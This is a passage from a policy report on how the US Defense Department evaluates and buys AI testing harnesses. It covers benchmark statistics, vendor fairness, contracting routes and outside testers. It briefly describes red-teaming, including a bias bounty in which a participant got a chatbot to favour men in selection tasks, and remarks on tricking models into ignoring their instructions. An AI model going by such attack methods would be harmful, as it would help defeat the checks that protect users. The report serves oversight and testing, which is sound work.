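| 1,600 | +1.6 to +6.4 | 90% |

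Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The 50-task row applies even to a large benchmark, because 400 tasks spread evenly over eight mission areas leave only 50 in each. A report might then rank A ahead on ports and B ahead on airfields when both differences could be due to chance.

The office can do better without writing more tasks if both models answer the same 400. A paired analysis is then the right one. Some mornings are hard for any model, and on those both will fail. The tasks that separate the models are the ones that only one of them gets right. Suppose the results fall out like this:

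| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 328 | 24 |
| A wrong | 8 | 40 |

A and B still score 88% and 84%, but they disagree on only 32 tasks, and A wins 24 of them. The standard error of the difference is now √(32 - 16²/400)/400, or 1.4 points, and the interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points. Because the interval excludes zero, A now ranks ahead of B, although the same scores were not enough to rank them before.

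Pairing narrows the interval because these models tend to fail on the same tasks. If they had shared only 8 failures, about the number expected by chance, the interval would have been as wide as the unpaired one. Testers cannot work out the number of shared failures from the two totals, so a harness that saves only final percentages discards information they need.

Running the same tasks several times shows how much a model's answers vary, but it does not replace writing new tasks. Four runs of 400 tasks are not equivalent to one run of 1,600 different tasks. If the model gives the same answers every time, the office learns nothing from the extra runs about how it would perform on other tasks.

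MYSTIC DEPOT is supposed to test each new model as it appears, and testing more models also gives luck a larger part in which one scores highest. If ten equally good models were each right 85% of the time, and each was tested on a separate set of 400 tasks, the best and worst scores would differ by about five and a half points on average. An official who bought the top model would be choosing it by luck. Testing the two or three leaders again on fresh tasks would guard against this and cost much less than a larger benchmark for all ten.

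None of this shows whether a four-point gap matters. The office should decide in advance the smallest difference that would justify a higher price or a change of supplier. If that difference is ten points, the 400-task test is good enough, since the upper end of even the unpaired interval is 8.8 points.

### Comparing people, models and teams

A model's score does not account for the analyst who will use it. DIU asked for a comparison that would show whether human-AI teams get better results than either people or AI working alone. This is a more demanding test than checking whether AI helps people, because the team must also outperform the AI.

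Whether an analyst and a model together do better than the model alone depends on how well the analyst checks the model's work. Suppose the model gets 88% of the port tasks right. An analyst reviews its lists, corrects half of its mistakes and wrongly changes 5% of its right answers. The team scores 89.6%, a little better than the model alone. If the analyst wrongly changes 10% of the right answers, the team scores 85.2%, worse than the model alone. The DARPA pilots who overrode their AI too early made this kind of mistake.

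CSIS recommended a simpler design, which it called an uplift study, in which people do the same task with and without AI. It wanted measures such as decision time saved and errors avoided, chosen separately for different kinds of work, including targeting and logistics. It cited a study in which software developers took longer when they used AI tools, which is a reason to measure time instead of assuming a saving. For an office that has already decided to keep people in charge, an uplift study shows whether AI helps them. DIU's third group, the AI working alone, also shows whether human review improves the answers.

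Analysts remember tasks they have already done, so a fair trial cannot have them do the same morning's work first alone and then with the model. Testers can instead have each analyst do half of the mornings alone and half with the model, then swap the halves for the next analyst, so that every morning is tested under both conditions. DIU also wanted experts to assess workload and usability, which can differ between tools that produce equally accurate lists.

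In these trials, analysts do 400 tasks alone and 400 with the model, which takes 400 hours at half an hour per task. The office can reuse the human-only results as long as the tasks and staff training stay the same, but each new model needs another 200 hours of trials with analysts. That is hard to fit within Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models, so an office could realistically run the automated tests on every model and limit human trials to the one or two it might buy and to major updates to the one it already uses.

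If the model alone beats the team, the office would do better to look at how the analysts went wrong than to remove them. Average accuracy may hide a rare mistake that only a person would catch, and a commander may need someone who can explain and answer for the result. The analysts may need training, or a screen that shows which report supports each ship on the list.

### What equal treatment of vendors could mean

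DIU also required that the evaluation give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". Systemic advantage is difficult to define because every test favours some systems over others. If the port task requires reading thirty reports at once, a model that can take in long documents will do better than one that cannot, which is fair because the job itself requires that reading. It would be unfair if the harness sent long instructions that the job did not need and the other model failed because of them.

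The requirement makes sense if it rules out advantages unrelated to the job. The agency can guard against several of these by giving every system the same tasks, information, time limit and scoring rules, and by publishing the interface so that any firm can connect to it. It can also give each vendor the same amount of time to adjust its model's instructions, since wording that works well for one model may work badly for another. Vendors could do this on practice tasks, so that none sees the real ones.

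The harness also needs testing. Staff can run one open model twice under two different names, and the scores should agree within the expected margin. They can connect the same model through two adapters to see whether either adapter lowers the score. If an AI model does the grading, it may give higher scores to answers written in the style of its own family of models, so staff can switch to a grader from another developer and see whether the vendors' ranking changes.

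The test setup will still favour some vendors. A firm that sells its model only through its own cloud cannot take part in a test on an air-gapped network. A harness that needs access to a model's internals as it runs will suit open models and exclude many commercial ones. Some systems combine a model with a search engine and a memory, so their results depend on whether the test allows those extras. Officials could compare complete products or the models alone, but the two comparisons may rank vendors differently. An office buying a complete product should compare complete products. The report should state which comparison officials made and which vendors could not take part.

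Equal treatment also depends on who supplies the harness. A builder that also sells AI models would have the same conflict of interest as Scale AI, since every design choice could favour its own product, even by accident. The agency would need at least the right to inspect the scoring software and the ability to rerun the tests itself.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is one model for handling test data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on the scheme in July 2026. According to NIST, organisations submit a task and an original data set that others cannot see, and developers submit models. NIST then measures the models on the same data and by the same metrics, so developers can see how theirs compare with others. Developers cannot train on the test data, which removes a common source of unfairness. The data may still suit some systems better than others, and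 because anyone can join, NIST would need to watch for firms with an interest in both the data and the models.

Even a perfectly fair test would not guarantee fair purchasing. The Pentagon has opened its classified environments to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. It had previously used Anthropic's models on classified work, but after a contract dispute it labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic challenged in court. A high benchmark score would not have settled that dispute, but the harness could show officials how much performance they give up, if any, when they exclude a vendor.

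### No award announced by December 2026

DIU does not appear to have announced an award for MYSTIC DEPOT by early December 2026, more than eight months after the deadline. DIU says on its *open solicitations* page that it often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant late May to late June.

The press does report some of DIU's selections. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026), published on 4 December, covered one for a command and control project. The lack of news about MYSTIC DEPOT could mean that DIU is still negotiating, has dropped the project, or made an award without publicity, which would not be surprising for a tool meant partly for top-secret networks.

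Without a named winner or a published result, there is no public evidence that any firm can supply everything DIU asked for in one product. Each part looks feasible alone, but combining them is hard because the harness has to accept any model, run on an isolated network and support trials with human analysts while new models keep arriving. Other offices also wanted testing built into what they bought. Five days after DIU's notice, the Office of Naval Intelligence (2026) asked firms for "evaluation-driven" AI applications to speed up its analysts' work. Such an office still has to work out its own way of testing or accept the vendor's.

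## Choosing a contract for testing tools

How an agency buys a testing tool affects which firms can compete, how soon work starts, and whether officials can later look inside the tool or replace its supplier. American defence offices have four routes that are meant to be quicker than a full competition under the FAR. They can run a staged competition, as DIU did for MYSTIC DEPOT. They can also order from the firms that the Pentagon approved for AI testing in 2022, pay a small firm to develop its research, or buy from an online marketplace where firms post short sales videos.

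### DIU's staged competition

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys through a commercial solutions opening (CSO), a staged competition in which firms answer a broadly stated problem with short proposals. Its *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026) sets out the rules common to all its competitions, and DIU posts each problem separately. A winner signs an other transaction agreement (OT), which is often for prototypes and is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules.

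A firm first sends a solution brief, which DIU recommends keeping to five written pages or fifteen slides. In it, the firm describes the technology, states whether the product already exists or needs development, and summarises its funding or sales. DIU assesses whether the idea is relevant to the problem, technically sound, and new or underused in government. It then invites some firms to pitch, in person or by video. At the pitch, a firm must give a rough price and schedule and explain any limits on the government's use of the firm's intellectual property. Finally, DIU asks the firms it prefers for a full written proposal with a statement of work and a total price, and negotiates terms with them. DIU does not normally pay firms for these steps, and it can cancel its request for a proposal at any point before award.

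A small testing company therefore has to write only a few pages before it hears whether DIU is interested. The drawback is that price and data rights (the terms on which the government may use, copy and share what a firm delivers) come up only at the second stage. For a testing tool, data rights can matter more than price. If a firm lets an agency run its harness but not read the scoring code, officials cannot find out why a model's score fell after an update. DIU does consider the "potential impact of data rights assertions" at the pitch, but it lists this last of seven factors and does not state their weights.

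DIU judges each brief by how well the idea answers the problem and does not score it against the other briefs. This suits a broad problem, since it would be hard to rank a firm that offers a whole harness against one that offers only a method for writing benchmarks. But DIU receives more briefs than it can fund, so it may find merit in a brief and still not invite the firm to pitch. Officials must then be choosing between firms, and the criteria include little about how, beyond a general statement that DIU may favour firms with more potential to advance its mission. A rejected firm could struggle to tell whether its harness was weak or DIU had too many others to choose from.

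Every submission must also be unclassified, so firms cannot show results from classified work and DIU cannot learn from the proposals how a harness behaves on a top-secret network. In September 2026 DIU asked for software to track space and missile threats, and ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that firms would demonstrate it in an unclassified test environment. Firms also had to be able to obtain a facility clearance and provide staff who held top-secret clearances. Such conditions narrow the field. DIU accepts submissions from foreign-owned firms and, in *Work With Us*, invites companies from allied countries, but a firm that cannot get clearances may be unable to sign an agreement.

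Work under a CSO should generally last no more than 24 months, but firms are more likely to be affected by the limit on how long a pitch stays valid, which is 180 days. If DIU likes an idea but finds no money for it in that time, the firm is no longer eligible for an award in that competition. If DIU heard pitches for MYSTIC DEPOT in April and May 2026, the 180 days would end between late September and late November for any firm it had not yet asked for a proposal.

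DIU changed these rules on 13 March 2026, two days after MYSTIC DEPOT opened, when an amendment replaced the text in force since 2020. The new text governs all solution briefs unless the individual notice provides otherwise, and it has no separate rule for competitions already under way. It therefore appears to cover every MYSTIC DEPOT brief that arrived from 13 March until the deadline. The position of briefs sent in the first two days is less clear. DIU probably treated them the same way, since it would be odd to judge rivals under two sets of rules, but a careful firm would have asked DIU which rules applied.

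### Who pays for a prototype, and who can audit it

Congress sets the conditions for prototype OTs in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, which is section 4022 of Title 10. Its definition of a prototype is broad enough to include a pilot of commercial software, so a testing harness fits easily. The DoD may use an OT only if at least one of these conditions holds:

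- A nontraditional defence contractor or a non-profit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants outside government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the total cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify it.

A nontraditional contractor is a firm that, for at least the past year, has done no DoD work subject to full coverage under the government's cost accounting standards. The definition doesn't depend on size, so a very large software company can qualify.

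Suppose a traditional contractor wants to build a $3 million harness prototype on its own, and no official has found exceptional circumstances. The firm must cover a third of the cost, $1 million, and the DoD pays the other $2 million. Costs from before the agreement, including money already spent on the product, count towards the firm's share only if the firm incurred them after negotiations began and in anticipation of the deal, and an official approves them in writing.

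The firm could avoid the payment by bringing in a partner. If a nontraditional AI company writes the scoring software, and officials accept that as significant participation, the DoD can pay the full $3 million. Congress did not define "significant", so the decision depends largely on officials' judgement. The rule gives large contractors a reason to work with new firms, which may be better at testing AI. It could also encourage large contractors to give a small partner just enough work to qualify.

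The other sum, $5 million, concerns oversight. An agreement that provides for more than that in payments must include a clause that lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the records of the firms involved. The threshold applies to payments, not to the cost of the project. A $6 million harness prototype that the DoD pays for in full needs the clause. If a traditional contractor builds the same prototype alone and pays its third of the cost, the DoD pays only $4 million and the clause is not compulsory. On those terms, the clause is compulsory only if the project costs more than $7.5 million.

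Congress also wrote exceptions into the clause. It does not apply to firms that have not signed another agreement giving the government audit access in the past year, which probably includes many of the start-ups DIU hopes to attract. Firms whose only government agreements in that year were OTs or cooperative agreements only have to open the kinds of records they had already agreed to open. The head of the contracting office can waive the clause if applying it would be against the public interest, but must first tell Congress and the Comptroller General why. GAO's right to examine records ends three years after the final payment.

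Even with the clause in force, GAO would be examining a firm's records, which would show where the money went. The agency has to negotiate its own right to check whether the harness scores models correctly.

The statute requires extra approvals for prototypes expected to cost the DoD more than $100 million, and notice to Congress above $500 million. A testing tool is unlikely to reach either figure, so the main outside check on most harness purchases is an audit clause that may not apply. In GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), defence officials praised the flexibility of OTs but acknowledged that they give less oversight of contractors' costs than standard contracts do.

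### The 2022 testing agreements

The DoD had already built a purchasing route just for AI testing. In February 2021 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a forerunner of CDAO, asked for proposals for blanket purchase agreements (BPAs), standing arrangements that let offices place individual orders with approved vendors. It expected to sign 15 to 25, according to the trade site GovConWire (Edwards, 2021). Early in 2022 JAIC announced agreements with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses and 35 large ones.

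The announcement gave a ceiling of $15 million for each agreement. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) instead applies the $15 million limit to each order and sets a ceiling of $249.5 million for the whole arrangement. The guide's version makes more sense, because 79 agreements at $15 million each would total almost $1.2 billion. The overall ceiling would let the DoD place about 16 maximum-size orders.

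An office could order a test harness, a labelled data set, a test plan, or a team to run the tests. Any federal contracting officer could place an order without paying a fee. For orders above $3,500, the officer was to send the request to all the vendors, and the guide recommended giving them ten days to reply. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services*, a one-page summary for buyers, gave an expected order time of under 90 days. CDAO also offered help with intellectual property, and the 2022 announcement mentioned a matrix to help offices write their requirements.

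The contracting officer in charge of the overall agreements did not approve or oversee individual orders. A losing vendor could complain to an ombudsman. According to the guide, GAO would hear a protest about a defence order only if the order was worth more than $25 million, which ruled out any order under a $15 million limit. This spared buyers delay, but a vendor who thought an office had written a test requirement around a competitor's product could not appeal to GAO.

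Public records show no orders under these agreements. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*, a page in a commercial database of federal awards, listed a total of $0 for all vendors about three years after the agreements began. The database's pages for individual vendors match this. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0016*, for a small consulting firm, listed no orders in August 2025, and HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, for Scale AI, listed none in June 2026, with 0% of the overall ceiling used. HigherGov relies on official award data, which can have gaps, and a classified order might not appear, but the records are unlikely to have missed a busy programme completely.

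No official explanation is public, but there are some clues. An office ordering through CDAO had to prepare seven documents, including market research and its own cost estimate, which is hard to write for a kind of tool the office has never bought. The agreements came with no funding, so the office also had to use its own. JAIC chose the vendors in January 2022, before most defence offices were thinking about language models, so later buyers may have doubted that these were the right firms.

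Buyers could also contract in other ways. Scale AI held one of these agreements, but its 2024 work for the DoD on a testing framework does not appear as an order under it.

The agreements did not fail for lack of willing sellers. Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement*, a list on a contract-tracking site, includes vendors ranging from Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to tiny consultancies. Several of them also build AI systems. "Small" is a loose label here too, since HigherGov's record classes Scale AI as a small business.

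The list has since closed to new firms. The government decided not to admit any in fiscal 2025 and, in Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*, pointed interested companies to its online marketplace instead. Ordering ends in late January 2027 unless the DoD renews the agreements. The idea behind them is still sound, but a list of approved vendors goes out of date in a fast-moving field, and it doesn't help an office that lacks money for testing or someone who can describe what it needs.

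### Research awards to small firms

For testing methods that are not yet products, the DoD can use Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme that pays small firms to develop their ideas. A Phase II award funds the main development work. In its 2024 call for SBIR proposals, the U.S. Army had engineers or scientists review each proposal for technical promise, so a firm with a good method did not need a long record of government sales.

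In January 2026 Striveworks announced that it had won a Phase II award to provide AI testing for the Army, after a strong showing in an Army contest called xTechScalable AI 2. The company was to build its evaluation service further into Army systems, so that staff could compare models in real time and search for hidden weaknesses. It did not disclose the award's value. As a guide to scale, the U.S. Army's *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy* describes another contest whose fifteen winners could seek Phase II contracts worth up to $2 million. Two of those winners were small firms that worked with big contractors, Booz Allen Hamilton and RTX. Big contractors can supply things that small testing companies often lack, such as experience of military networks.

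An award of about $2 million might pay to adapt an existing tool, but would probably not cover a harness that runs at three levels of classification and supports trials with human analysts. This route lets the Army try an unproven method cheaply and drop it if it does not work.

The Striveworks award also raises a possible conflict of interest. The firm sells a platform for building and running AI models, and its testing tool could compare models that run on that platform, which already supports the Army's new command and control system. Its chief science officer promised commanders "objective, data-driven signals" for choosing between models, and the tool may well provide them. A few months later the DoD signed an agreement with Striveworks worth up to $70 million for the platform itself. The record reproduced in OrangeSlices' *DoW awards $70M IDIQ to AIOps leader Striveworks to Scale AI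 Deployments* (2026) lists one bidder and no money committed at signing. The testing award was probably worth much less to the firm than its platform business.

### The Tradewinds marketplace

Tradewinds is CDAO's programme for buying AI and other digital technology quickly. A firm that wants to sell through its online marketplace submits a five-minute video for a panel of experts to assess. If the panel approves it, the video goes into the marketplace as "awardable", and any DoD office can watch it and negotiate a purchase.

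This works because the assessment legally counts as the competition. Tradewinds calls the marketplace a collection of "post-competition video pitches" and cites the statutes and rules that the panel's procedure satisfies, including those for OTs. An office that finds a suitable harness can therefore buy it without inviting other firms to bid. Scale AI tells customers in *Contracts* that the process resembles a sole-source purchase but needs no further justification. Scale AI is a seller, but its description fits the official text.

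Tradewinds reports that it completed 80 awards worth $1.753 billion in 2025, with a median completion time of 45 days, and brought in 221 firms new to the department. The average award was about $22 million, though the total may include ceilings that buyers never reach, such as Striveworks' $70 million. The total covers all kinds of digital technology, with no separate figure for testing tools. *Awarded Solutions*, Tradewinds' public list of purchases, leaves out classified ones.

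This route is easier for new companies to enter than the 2022 agreements. The DoD reposted its call for videos in May 2026, and SamSearch's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace* (2026) gives 31 May 2027 as the closing date, so a company founded last year can still apply. DARPA has its own marketplace, ERIS, and a notice summarised by SamSearch (2026) called for tools that find weaknesses in AI hardware and software.

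The obvious weakness is that a five-minute video can show a clear dashboard but not important faults in a harness, such as dropping timeouts from the score or grading one developer's answers more generously than another's. The panel's approval lets an office buy without another competition, but it does not replace a trial. Offices may compare several approved products, so before signing, an office could test two or three harnesses with the same open model and the same fifty tasks with known answers. The median purchase takes 45 days, which leaves more than enough time for this.

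### Comparing the four routes

| | DIU competition | 2022 testing agreements | Small-business research award | Tradewinds marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often 60–90 days, by DIU's account | Under 90 days expected, with no recorded orders to check it | No figure for the Striveworks award | Median of 45 days in 2025, by its own count |
| Competition | DIU judges each idea against the problem | Officers send each request to all vendors | Scientific review or a contest | A panel assesses a video; no contest at purchase |
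| Who can enter | Most firms, including foreign-owned ones, if they can get any clearances needed | The vendors approved in 2022 | Small firms, sometimes with large partners | Firms whose videos the panel approves |
| Data rights | Firm states its limits at the pitch; both sides then negotiate | Each office sets terms, with CDAO's help | Not public for Striveworks | Buyer and firm negotiate |
| Oversight | GAO audit clause above $5 million in payments, with exceptions | Ordering officer, and an ombudsman for complaints | Army reviewers at selection | Depends on the type of contract the buyer uses |

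The speeds are not strictly comparable. Two are forecasts or general claims, and the periods measured probably start at different points. MYSTIC DEPOT still has no announced award, which shows how imprecise such figures are.

The best type of contract depends on what an agency is buying. A harness that has to work across many programmes and on closed networks is a development project, and DIU's process lets officials shape it during negotiations. An office that needs a standard product for unclassified work would probably do better in the marketplace, provided it runs its own trial first. A small award suits a method that exists only in a research paper. For people to run tests or label data, an order from a list of approved vendors still makes sense in principle, though the 2022 list suggests that offices do not use one just because it exists.

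Officials may also keep to the kind of contract they know. In March 2025 Hegseth called for more modern ways of buying software in a memorandum. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), published nine months later, found no real increase in the use of OTs and similar methods or in spending on them.

### Production without a second competition

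A prototype usually leads to further work, and the terms for that work may be the most important part of the contract. Under the U.S. Code, the DoD can give the firms that built a prototype a follow-on production contract without a new competition, if it chose them for the prototype competitively and they completed it successfully. A short brief and a pitch to DIU can meet the first condition, so once the prototype succeeds, an agency could deploy the same firm's harness across the whole department. For awards above $100 million, a senior official must find that the award is essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress.

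The statute allows this even if the original request for proposals did not mention production. But if officials want to use an ordinary contract for the production stage, *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, a defence procurement rule, requires that both the OT notice and the OT agreement provided for it. DIU avoids this problem by including the possibility in its notices and agreements. The Defense Acquisition University's guide advises that competition at the prototype stage is "especially important" where an agency may rely on this power.

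There is a good case for the power to skip a second competition. A second one takes months, and meanwhile the agency either goes without the harness or pays to keep the prototype running. The winner of the first stage has already shown that its product works, which is better evidence than a rival's proposal. Few firms would also put money into a prototype without a reasonable chance of production work. The traditional contractor that paid $1 million towards a $3 million prototype would need about $10 million of production work to earn it back at a 10% margin. It would not have to share production costs, because the one-third condition applies only to prototypes.

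Another reason to stay with one supplier is that officials can compare this year's models with last year's if every office uses the same test harness for years.

One concern when choosing a contract is that a testing harness becomes hard to replace once several programmes use it. Their staff write tasks in its format, build adapters for it and keep years of scores from it. A different harness may score the same answers differently, for instance by counting timeouts as failures. An agency that changed supplier could therefore see a score fall without any change in the model. It would have to rerun old models to restore the comparison, and some of those may no longer be available. The agency is therefore likely to stay with its supplier, which can then raise its price. The supplier's early design decisions, such as how to score timeouts, would also continue to affect which models the department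 judges to be good.

DIU's rules make it fairly easy for this to happen gradually. The parties can agree to extend a prototype to new missions, including those of other agencies, and DIU wanted the MYSTIC DEPOT harness to serve several programmes from the start. The rules also define success generously. The programme manager and the agreements officer can declare a project complete because it met its key technical goals or its agreed measures, or because it produced "a particularly favorable or unexpected result that justifies the transition to production". They can also move one part into production while others are unfinished, so an agency might start using the scoring software across the department before anyone has shown that the same product works on an isolated network. The officials who make that decision may also have chosen the firm.

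How often prototypes lead to this kind of dependence is unknown. According to GAO, the DoD committed more than $16 billion to prototype OTs in fiscal 2024 and reported $2 billion in production OTs. But the department does not track how many standard production contracts grew out of prototypes, so it cannot tell how many prototypes reached production. Ten of the 18 weapon systems GAO examined planned to switch to standard contracts for production, which would bring back some of the cost oversight that OTs lack. The switch would not reduce a supplier's control over a testing method, since the same firm could hold the new contract. No public case shows a harness supplier taking advantage of such dependence, and the concern is based on how software purchases tend to go.

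An agency can do most to protect itself before it signs the prototype agreement, while several firms still want the work. At that stage it can agree production prices and secure the rights to export its tasks, answers and scores in a format that other software can read, and to let another contractor see the scoring code in confidence. The statute already allows an agreement to provide for giving the prototype to another contractor as government equipment, but this is of little use if the data rights don't allow that contractor to change anything. The agency can also write strict measures of success into the agreement. A harness, for example, might have to reproduce the known scores of an open model, catch wrong answers that staff have planted, and run on an isolated network after government staff install it without the firm's help.

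The strongest protection is to pay two firms to build prototypes, but this could double the cost of a $3 million harness. A cheaper option is for government staff to maintain a basic open-source harness and run a tenth of the tasks through it each year. If the results differ from those of the supplier's tool by more than chance would explain, staff have reason to ask why, and they will have kept enough skill to change supplier if the answer is poor.

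## Hiring outside testers and keeping them independent

People still have to write a testing tool's tasks, attack the models and judge the answers. In 2024 the CDAO bought this work for language models from several outsiders. It hired Scale AI to write tests, offered prize money to members of the public who could draw biased answers from a chatbot, and worked with a non-profit group to have military clinicians test three models. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the findings are mostly out of date, but the way the CDAO organised the work is still useful to any agency that wants to hire testers.

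### Scale AI's language-model tests

The CDAO gave Scale a one-year contract in February 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating* (2024), the main difficulty is that a language model's answers are harder to mark than those of a program that recognises cats and dogs. An expert can test the image program by holding back some labelled pictures and counting its mistakes. A language model can give five accurate answers to one question, and the differences in wording may still change the meaning.

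Scale planned to have DoD staff help write questions with good example answers. Reviewers would check in several rounds that each answer was as good as one from a competent person in the military. Scale would then run existing models on this held-out data and write model cards, short documents describing each model's suitable uses and performance. One planned test covered organising findings from after-action reports, in which units record what went well and badly. Officials also wanted new models to get a baseline score almost automatically and, eventually, an alert whenever a model went outside the subjects the tests covered.

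The rounds of review were probably the most valuable part of this plan, because someone who has written after-action reports will notice when a fluent summary leaves out a shortage of spare parts. The alert is much harder to build. A model tested on Army reports may summarise a naval one just as confidently, so separate software has to compare each new request with the tested ones and issue the warning.

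Neither Scale nor the CDAO appears to have published any scores or model cards from the contract. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes the work as a pilot. Two years after the work began, DIU and ODNI were asking industry for a harness and a way to build benchmarks. Scale's framework had therefore probably not become the department's standard, though some offices may use it.

### Prize money for biased answers

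In July 2023 the CDAO was already looking for firms to develop and run a public contest, an "AI bias bounty", according to *CDAO Issues Industry Call for AI Bias Bounty Program* (Edwards, 2023). The idea comes from computer security, where organisations pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. The DoD has done this since 2016 under the name "Hack the Pentagon".

Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, ran the first AI bounty from 29 January to 27 February 2024 with a prize fund of $24,000. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), they used a legal definition of bias. A finding counted if the chatbot's answers disproportionately affected a group that federal law protects, for example by race, sex or age.

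*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, securingdev, describes the contest in detail. Researchers typed invented but realistic DoD tasks into a chat window connected to an open model, and clicked a button to report biased answers. The first 35 to produce five valid findings competed for the prize money, most of which went to the top three. The winner submitted 150 findings. When he asked the model which companies' proposals should go forward, it regularly chose those led by men with English names. When he asked it to pick people for medical research, it tended to choose young men, even though his instructions called for a diverse group.

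He also had the model choose three people from a list of five, and it chose the same three ten times in a row. He put the probability of this happening at random below 0.06%. It is actually one in a billion, because there are ten possible trios and a random picker would have to repeat its first choice nine times. But repetition alone does not show bias, since the model may favour the names at the top of the list. To test for bias, a tester has to swap the names or sexes between otherwise identical candidates and see whether the choice follows them. The winner did this later in the contest, changing one factor at a time.

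He complained mainly about the judging. The organisers began without a scale for rating findings. They rejected answers in which the model used words such as "may" or "likely", so a statement that women were likely to be caretakers at home did not count. Bugcrowd and ConductorAI rated some findings differently, and when he asked for a correction, about a dozen of his findings lost their status. Sometimes the reviewers reproduced a finding and then told him, without giving reasons, that the client saw no bias in it.

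This account comes from one participant, who was angry when some of it happened, though he also thanked the organisers for trying something new and called their later meeting with him productive. It suggests a weakness that other contests could share. The testers were independent, but the people who decided what counted as a fault worked for a client that was also exploring how to use such models. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing examples of valid and invalid findings before the contest, and by sending disputes to a judge who has no part in buying or promoting the system.

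### Military clinicians as testers

The CDAO promised a second bounty but gave no date. In the autumn of 2024 it ran a larger exercise with Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* treats the first bounty and this exercise as parts of the same crowdsourced red-teaming programme.

More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as an advisory chatbot. They used fictional patients to protect privacy. According to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), the testers produced over 800 findings of possible bias and vulnerability. A DoD spokesperson said that some of the bias related to demographics but gave little detail.

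Clinicians can recognise a dangerous answer that sounds reasonable. A security researcher might not notice that a summary had left out a patient's penicillin allergy. But clinicians have less practice at tricking a model into ignoring its instructions, so testing a medical chatbot properly would take both groups.

The figure of 800 findings is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations the participants had. If each of the 200 had ten conversations, there would be two findings for every five conversations. If each had 100, there would be one for every 25. The total also mixes serious errors with trivial ones and does not show which model did worst. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) reported that officials kept the models' names from participants to prevent bias. That was sensible during the test, but a hospital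 choosing between products would want the names afterwards.

All the participants were volunteers. People who volunteer to test AI may be unusually keen on it or unusually suspicious of it, so their findings do not show how often an ordinary nurse would have problems with it. The organisers said they had designed the exercise to minimise selection bias, and internal and external reviewers checked the plan, but no design removes this bias while participation is voluntary.

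The CDAO intended to turn the results into benchmark data sets for judging future vendors. That is a good use of them if the data sets also include questions that the models answered well. A benchmark made only from questions that the three original models answered badly would give those models very low scores. A new model with different weaknesses would look much better, even if it made just as many mistakes overall.

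### After 2024

The CDAO also promised a playbook to help other parts of the DoD run their own crowdsourced tests. It is unclear from public sources whether anyone finished it. Slides Johnson (2025) presented that September, apparently describing the CDAO's work, still listed red-teaming of advanced models among its activities.

In December DefenseScoop (2025) reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff from the CDAO. Its chief, Douglas Matty, was leaving to work on the Golden Dome missile-defence project. Staff who ran a contest know details that seldom reach the final report, such as which instructions confused participants and which reviewers disagreed. If they leave, the next office to hire a tester will depend more on the tester's advice.

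### How a tester's other business can affect its work

Scale already had one kind of conflict of interest in 2024, because it was developing AI for military commands while writing tests for the CDAO. Such an arrangement is more likely to lead to unintentional bias in the choice of tasks than to deliberate cheating. Suppose a company sells a tool that is unusually good with long documents and also writes a benchmark for a headquarters. Its engineers have spent years on long documents, so they fill the benchmark with them. Even if every task is realistic, the benchmark will favour the company's product over rivals that are better at short, urgent messages.

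A tester may also want the developer as a customer. When the CDAO hired Scale AI, the company's partners included Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it described itself as the leading testing partner for frontier AI companies. A firm in that position has a reason to go easy on a client's model, but it also has a reason to be strict, since developers pay testers to find faults before the public does. The reason to be strict is probably stronger when the report stays private. The tester is under more pressure to be lenient when its report could lose the developer a defence contract.

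Ownership creates a more lasting tie. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own language models, bought a stake in Scale, which was 49% without voting rights according to press reports. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. The CDAO's one-year contract should have ended by about February 2025 unless the office extended it, so Meta's investment probably did not influence the original tests.

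Scale announced that it would build the DoD's benchmarks into its own testing platform. If the benchmarks are still there, Scale, which is partly owned by Meta, holds questions that the DoD may want to put to Meta's models. There is no public evidence that Meta has seen them, and a shareholder has no automatic right to a company's client data. But the DoD would be relying on Scale's internal controls and would need the right to inspect them.

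Moving the work into government removes these commercial ties but not every conflict. The Federation's fellow wanted the CDAO's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to do the red-teaming. The CDAO created that cell in December 2024 to speed up the delivery of AI, so its staff would be looking for reasons to delay the products they were supposed to deliver. For weapons, the DoD addressed this problem with DOT&E, which is outside the programmes it judges. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* described the cuts to DOT&E as removing an "independent choke point".

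### Conflict-of-interest rules and separate contracts

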